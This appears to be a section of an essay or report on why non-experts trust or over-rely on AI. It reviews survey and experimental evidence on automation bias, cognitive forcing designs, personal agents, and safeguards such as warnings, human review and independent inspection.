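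Comparisons between countries are more hopeful. In emerging economies, 80% of people used AI regularly and 57% were willing to trust it, compared with 58% and 39% in advanced economies. Gillespie and colleagues report that such differences remained after they allowed for age and education. But an online survey in Nigeria or India probably reaches a better-off part of the population than one in Norway, and better-off people trusted AI more in this study. People in emerging economies were also more confident in technology companies and in their countries' regulations, which could help explain their trust alongside their own use of AI.

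In the persuasion experiment, an AI adviser with a helpful track record was more persuasive than one without, and people rated it as more reliable. A good record didn't make human advisers more persuasive, but the advantage of true claims over false ones was clearest when the adviser was human. People had learned whether the AI was generally helpful, but not necessarily when to believe it.

A very reliable tool may lead people to rely on it too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more mistakes through over-reliance when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a tool for recipes is nearly always right, it is reasonable to stop checking it, because checking would be more trouble than the rare mistakes. But a single mistake about a drug can outweigh years of saved time.

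#### People with a little experience

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest experiment on this question, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom. Participants looked at pictures of planes and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds with seven or ten seconds for each plane. After most answers, they received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The experiment randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether its source was described as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

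Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI. Familiarity, such as having heard about AI from friends or the news, and experience, such as having programmed or used certain applications, each made up two-fifths of the score. Two quiz questions made up the other fifth. They then estimated how often people with different backgrounds changed their answer after advice from the algorithm, in percent:

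| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19 | 29 | 22 |
| Knowledge | 22 | 25 | 16 |
| Experience | 20 | 25 | 18 |
| Combined score | 20 | 25 | 16 |

People with almost no background in AI were a little wary of the algorithm, people with some background followed it most, and people with a lot of background followed it least. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to feel that they understand AI but not enough to recognise its limits. Reliance peaked at about the average score, so "some background" here means what an ordinary participant had.

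An easy chatbot would move many non-specialists from no experience to some experience, the level at which people followed the algorithm most. It probably wouldn't bring them to the highest level of experience. But the experiment compared different people at one moment, so it doesn't show that a person's willingness to follow the algorithm changes in this way as they learn.

The figures for changed answers include people who accepted correct advice, so they don't measure over-reliance alone. Among participants who had done badly in the practice rounds, about half of the changes made by those with little background in AI were improvements, compared with nearly 70% for those with a lot. Background therefore seems to have improved people's judgment of when to follow the algorithm. However, the figures for the highest level of knowledge are uncertain, since only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered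 both quiz questions fully correctly.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets' trust in the algorithm better matched its accuracy. Their training, which covers AI, may be the reason, but the researchers acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets may also have differed from the public in other ways, since they had chosen a military career and fewer than half of those the course director emailed took part. Even if the training works, few people will get anything similar.

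### From a useful tool to the company behind it

People sometimes extend their trust from a product to its maker. A man whose washing machine has worked for fifteen years may buy the same brand again, which is sensible because he wants another good washing machine. But people often fear other things from AI companies, such as job losses or the misuse of their data, and a good answer from a chatbot about council tax is no evidence about those. This would explain why heavy users of AI in the United States worry about privacy as much as people who don't use it.

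Gillespie and colleagues' results suggest that people may trust AI tools because they trust institutions. Their statistical model had four influences on trust in AI. The strongest, with a coefficient of 0.62, combined belief that laws and safeguards are adequate with confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI. The coefficients for the others were 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for knowledge of AI and −0.08 for worry about risks. The knowledge measure included how well people thought they could use AI tools, which is the closest thing in the model to ease of use.

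Trust in turn had a coefficient of 0.43 on acceptance, and each influence also affected acceptance directly. The total effect on acceptance was therefore 0.17 + 0.62 × 0.43, or about 0.44, for institutions and 0.12 + 0.11 × 0.43, or about 0.17, for knowledge.

The gap is probably smaller than these numbers suggest. Being confident that technology companies will use AI in the public's interest is close to trusting AI, so the model partly uses trust to explain trust. People who like AI may also assume that the laws are adequate because they aren't worried about it. Still, the results don't support the idea that people come to trust AI mainly by becoming skilled with AI tools.

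Trust also depended on who would be using the AI. Fifty-two percent were willing to trust AI in healthcare, compared with 42% for AI in human resources, such as hiring. In advanced economies, 78% had at least moderate confidence in universities and healthcare organisations to develop and use AI in the public's interest, but only 64% had this confidence in big technology companies. In New Zealand, 46% had it in these companies.

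Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements* describes an experiment on whether news of AI's achievements earns trust. From a random sample of US adults, researchers assigned 744 people to read newspaper extracts about recent AI advances in language, medicine and personal relationships, and 747 to read about advances in the same fields that didn't involve AI. People trusted the AI advances much less. The gap was widest for relationships and narrowest for medicine. In medicine, people's understanding, their emotions and the benefits they saw for society accounted for about 90% of the gap, and the main factor was that people were less excited by the AI advance. In language the main factor was fear, and in relationships it was doubt about the benefit to society.

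The gap didn't depend on how much people already knew about AI or science, which suggests that more information may not close it. But the extracts differed in more than the presence of AI. In the language pair, one group read about ChatGPT and the other about how babies learn to speak, and only ChatGPT raises concerns about what a company will do with the technology. Reading about AI is also different from using it, so the experiment doesn't rule out that people would trust AI more after using a good tool than after reading a favorable headline.

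Recent polls show that people are wary of AI companies and their leaders. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that most Britons have negative opinions of AI firms, though tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. According to Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, three in five Britons do not like the largest AI companies. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*, from August 2026, reports a survey in which young people distrusted leading AI figures and nearly half expected AI to harm their careers. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reports the same distrust of technology executives in surveys on both sides of the Atlantic.

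Young people are among the heaviest users of AI, but ease of use has evidently not made them trust the companies that sell it. Trust in companies may take longer to develop than trust in a product, but social media has been easy to use for two decades, and digitally disengaged people in the UK trust social media companies even less than they trust the government. Their distrust may be weaker evidence than that of young people, because they have little experience of the products.

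### Making people think first

If people follow AI too readily, designers could make them stop and think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 Americans from the website Mechanical Turk. For each picture of a meal, participants had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

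In the simpler designs, the suggestion and an explanation appeared at once, sometimes with a note about how confident the AI was. The other designs used what the researchers call cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt people so that they think for themselves. People saw the suggestion only after clicking a button, only after making their own choice, or only after a wait of 30 seconds. Some participants had no AI. When the AI had the wrong ingredient, people chose as follows, in percent:

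| | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI that made people think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient | 49 | 8 | 27 |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64 | 48 |
| Picked another wrong ingredient | 51 | 27 | 26 |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance but came nowhere near removing it. On meals where the AI was wrong, people with no AI did much better than people with either kind. The forcing designs also raised the share of people who got the whole decision right on these meals, including the replacement, but only from 3% to 9%. The share who followed the wrong advice for the whole decision fell from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. Over all the meals, both kinds of AI helped about equally, with 56% and 57% of people picking the right ingredient, compared with 42% of people without AI.

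Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. People who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong, but average ratings hardly differed between the simple and forcing designs. On a five-point scale, the simple designs averaged 3.78 for liking and 3.91 for trust, while the forcing designs averaged 3.62 and 3.72. Neither difference was statistically significant. People did find the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64).

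For the whole decision, the forcing designs clearly improved the choices of people who enjoy thinking hard, but not of people who don't. Enjoying hard thinking is different from having technical knowledge, and the retired teacher may enjoy it more than most programmers. Still, a design that helps only people who like effort doesn't suit those who wanted an easy tool.

Tests with language models have had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some identified the assumptions behind a plan, some worked out what would happen if one step changed, some did both and some did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people who considered changes accepted it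 most often, but neither group differed reliably from the people who did no exercise. After adjustment for differences between participants, people who looked for assumptions gave less accurate feedback than people who did no exercise. Participants thought the exercise about changes was more helpful than the one about assumptions, although people who did it accepted faulty work more often.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a trial with 373 people in which three forcing designs, which slow people down so they have time to think, did not reduce bias from AI's recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. It also describes five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task oneself. This fits the distinction between how easy it is to ask AI a question and how easy it is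 to check the answer. Extra time to think doesn't help people who can't tell whether the answer is right.

People may judge AI answers better when they have better clues to whether those answers are right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), which summarises the same research, adds that explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while cited sources were associated with less over-reliance. However, a model that writes better would produce fewer inconsistencies without necessarily making fewer mistakes.

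Suppose a company tests two versions of a chatbot, one that answers tax questions at once and one that first asks users what they think the rule is. Users will probably prefer the faster one and may well say they trust it more. If the company measures success by satisfaction or self-reported trust, it will choose the version that leaves people less able to notice mistakes.

Some changes, such as a link to the council's own page, make a tool both more pleasant to use and easier to check. Designers could also interrupt people only when a mistake would have serious consequences, and not when they ask for a birthday poem. But the chatbot would have to recognise which questions are serious, and it might mistake the teacher's question about her grandson's visit for small talk.

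### Agents that act on a person's behalf

A personal agent is an AI system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened its agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send e-mail and make purchases through accounts the user connects. They compete with Meta's Muse.

People need less skill to use agents than to use chatbots. The teacher wouldn't have to find the council's form, copy her details into it or know which office to send it to. Someone who has poor eyesight or finds websites confusing could gain more from this than a programmer would.

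Agents also need far more trust than chatbots. A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until the teacher acts on it. An agent that misunderstood her grandson's visit could tell the council he had moved in, and she might learn of it only when her bill went up. She can decide whether to rely on each of a chatbot's answers, but she makes one large decision about an agent when she connects her accounts, before she has seen what it does with them.

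The argument that people learn from experience how far to trust a tool is therefore weaker for agents. The teacher is unlikely to read every message an agent sends, so she will notice a smaller share of its mistakes. An agent that does 20 things a week and gets 1% of them wrong will make about ten mistakes a year, and one of those could involve a payment.

Companies can have an agent ask permission before it spends money or sends a message, but if it asks twenty times a week, people will learn to press "yes" without reading. Participants in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment had a similar task. They reviewed an AI's plan before accepting its work, and asking them to think harder about the plan didn't reliably help. A spending limit, or a day in which to cancel anything the agent has done, would take less effort because people wouldn't have to predict the agent's mistakes.

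*Harris Poll finds AI curiosity outpaces trust* (2026) reports that 46% of Americans were at least potentially willing to use AI to manage money, though most of them wanted the right tools and assurances first. In the same poll, 45% used AI at least weekly, and nearly two-thirds trusted it less than advice from friends or family, which does not mean they distrusted it. The published summary gives no sample size or dates.

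### Earning the trust of people who will never be experts

Designers, regulators and researchers who consult the public have proposed different ways to protect people who can't judge AI for themselves. Designers mostly suggest changes to what appears on the screen, such as plain statements of a system's limits, marks on uncertain passages, and links to sources. *Beyond "Made with AI"* proposes showing readers a measure of a text's provenance, so that they can judge it by more than its fluency.

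The evidence on plain warnings is discouraging. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a randomised trial in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities in pictures. The researchers tested a permanent warning, highlighted uncertain words, and advice that hinted at the answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in some cases, but generally didn't make people better at knowing when to rely on the AI. Some people also became more confident after relying on it badly. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) also concludes that disclaimers don't work, but it studied only 52 people, most of them young, highly educated and good with technology.

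A warning that AI can make mistakes applies to every answer, so it doesn't help anyone decide which answer to doubt. A more specific warning might help, such as a line under the teacher's answer that she could act on: "Councils apply this rule differently. Yours can confirm it on this number."

Regulators have focused more on people's rights. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to avoid decisions made by a computer alone, if these have legal or similarly serious effects. Under the main exceptions, people can still ask for a human to review the decision and can contest it. The EU's AI Act adds a duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. These rights help people when others use AI on them, which making a chatbot easier to use cannot do.

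Members of the public at British workshops asked for an off switch, a regulator and the option of not using AI. When Gillespie and colleagues asked whether various measures would make people more willing to trust an AI system, 86% agreed that a right to keep their data out of it would, 84% chose monitoring of its accuracy, 84% a human who could override it, 82% clarity about who is accountable, and 74% independent checks. Such statements are easy to agree with, and people agreed with nearly all of them, so the figures are better evidence of a general wish for safeguards than of which one would work.

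The proposals differ greatly in how much they ask of the person they are meant to protect:

| Proposal | What the teacher would have to do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statements of limits | Read them and know when they apply | She stops noticing a warning that always appears |
| Human contact | Ring or visit, and explain the problem | The clerk repeats the computer's answer |
| A right to refuse | Know that AI is involved and ask for the alternative | The alternative gets slower or disappears |
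| Independent checks | Nothing, if she trusts the inspectors | The company changes the system after the check |

Human contact seems the most natural protection, but it works only if the person can disagree with the AI. Clerks who see the AI's decision first may over-rely on it, as the people judging meals did. Buçinca and colleagues' results suggest that clerks should form their own view before seeing the AI's, but this would take longer and reduce the savings that led the organisation to buy the system.

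A right to refuse AI matters even to people who never use that right. If patients can always reach a receptionist at their doctor's surgery, those who use the AI telephone line have chosen it, so their continued use is better evidence that they find it acceptable than if they had no alternative. The surgery also has a reason to keep the line good, because patients can stop using it. The right does little for patients if refusing the AI line means waiting three weeks.

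Trust based on independent checks is closest to the trust people place in other things they don't understand. Most people who use a lift don't know how its brakes work, but they trust it because lifts rarely fall and they assume somebody competent inspects them. Lifts are also very easy to use, but that has little to do with why people trust them. Inspection also makes the trust deserved, which a pleasant design can't do.

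People would then have to trust the inspectors instead. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 70% thought that AI needed regulation, but only 43% thought that existing laws were adequate. A chatbot is also harder to check than a lift, because people ask it about all kinds of subjects and its maker may change it every few weeks. Inspectors would have to test it again after each important change, one subject at a time, and publish the results in a form that non-specialists could use. The teacher doesn't need to know how the chatbot works, but it would help her to know how often it answers questions about council tax correctly.
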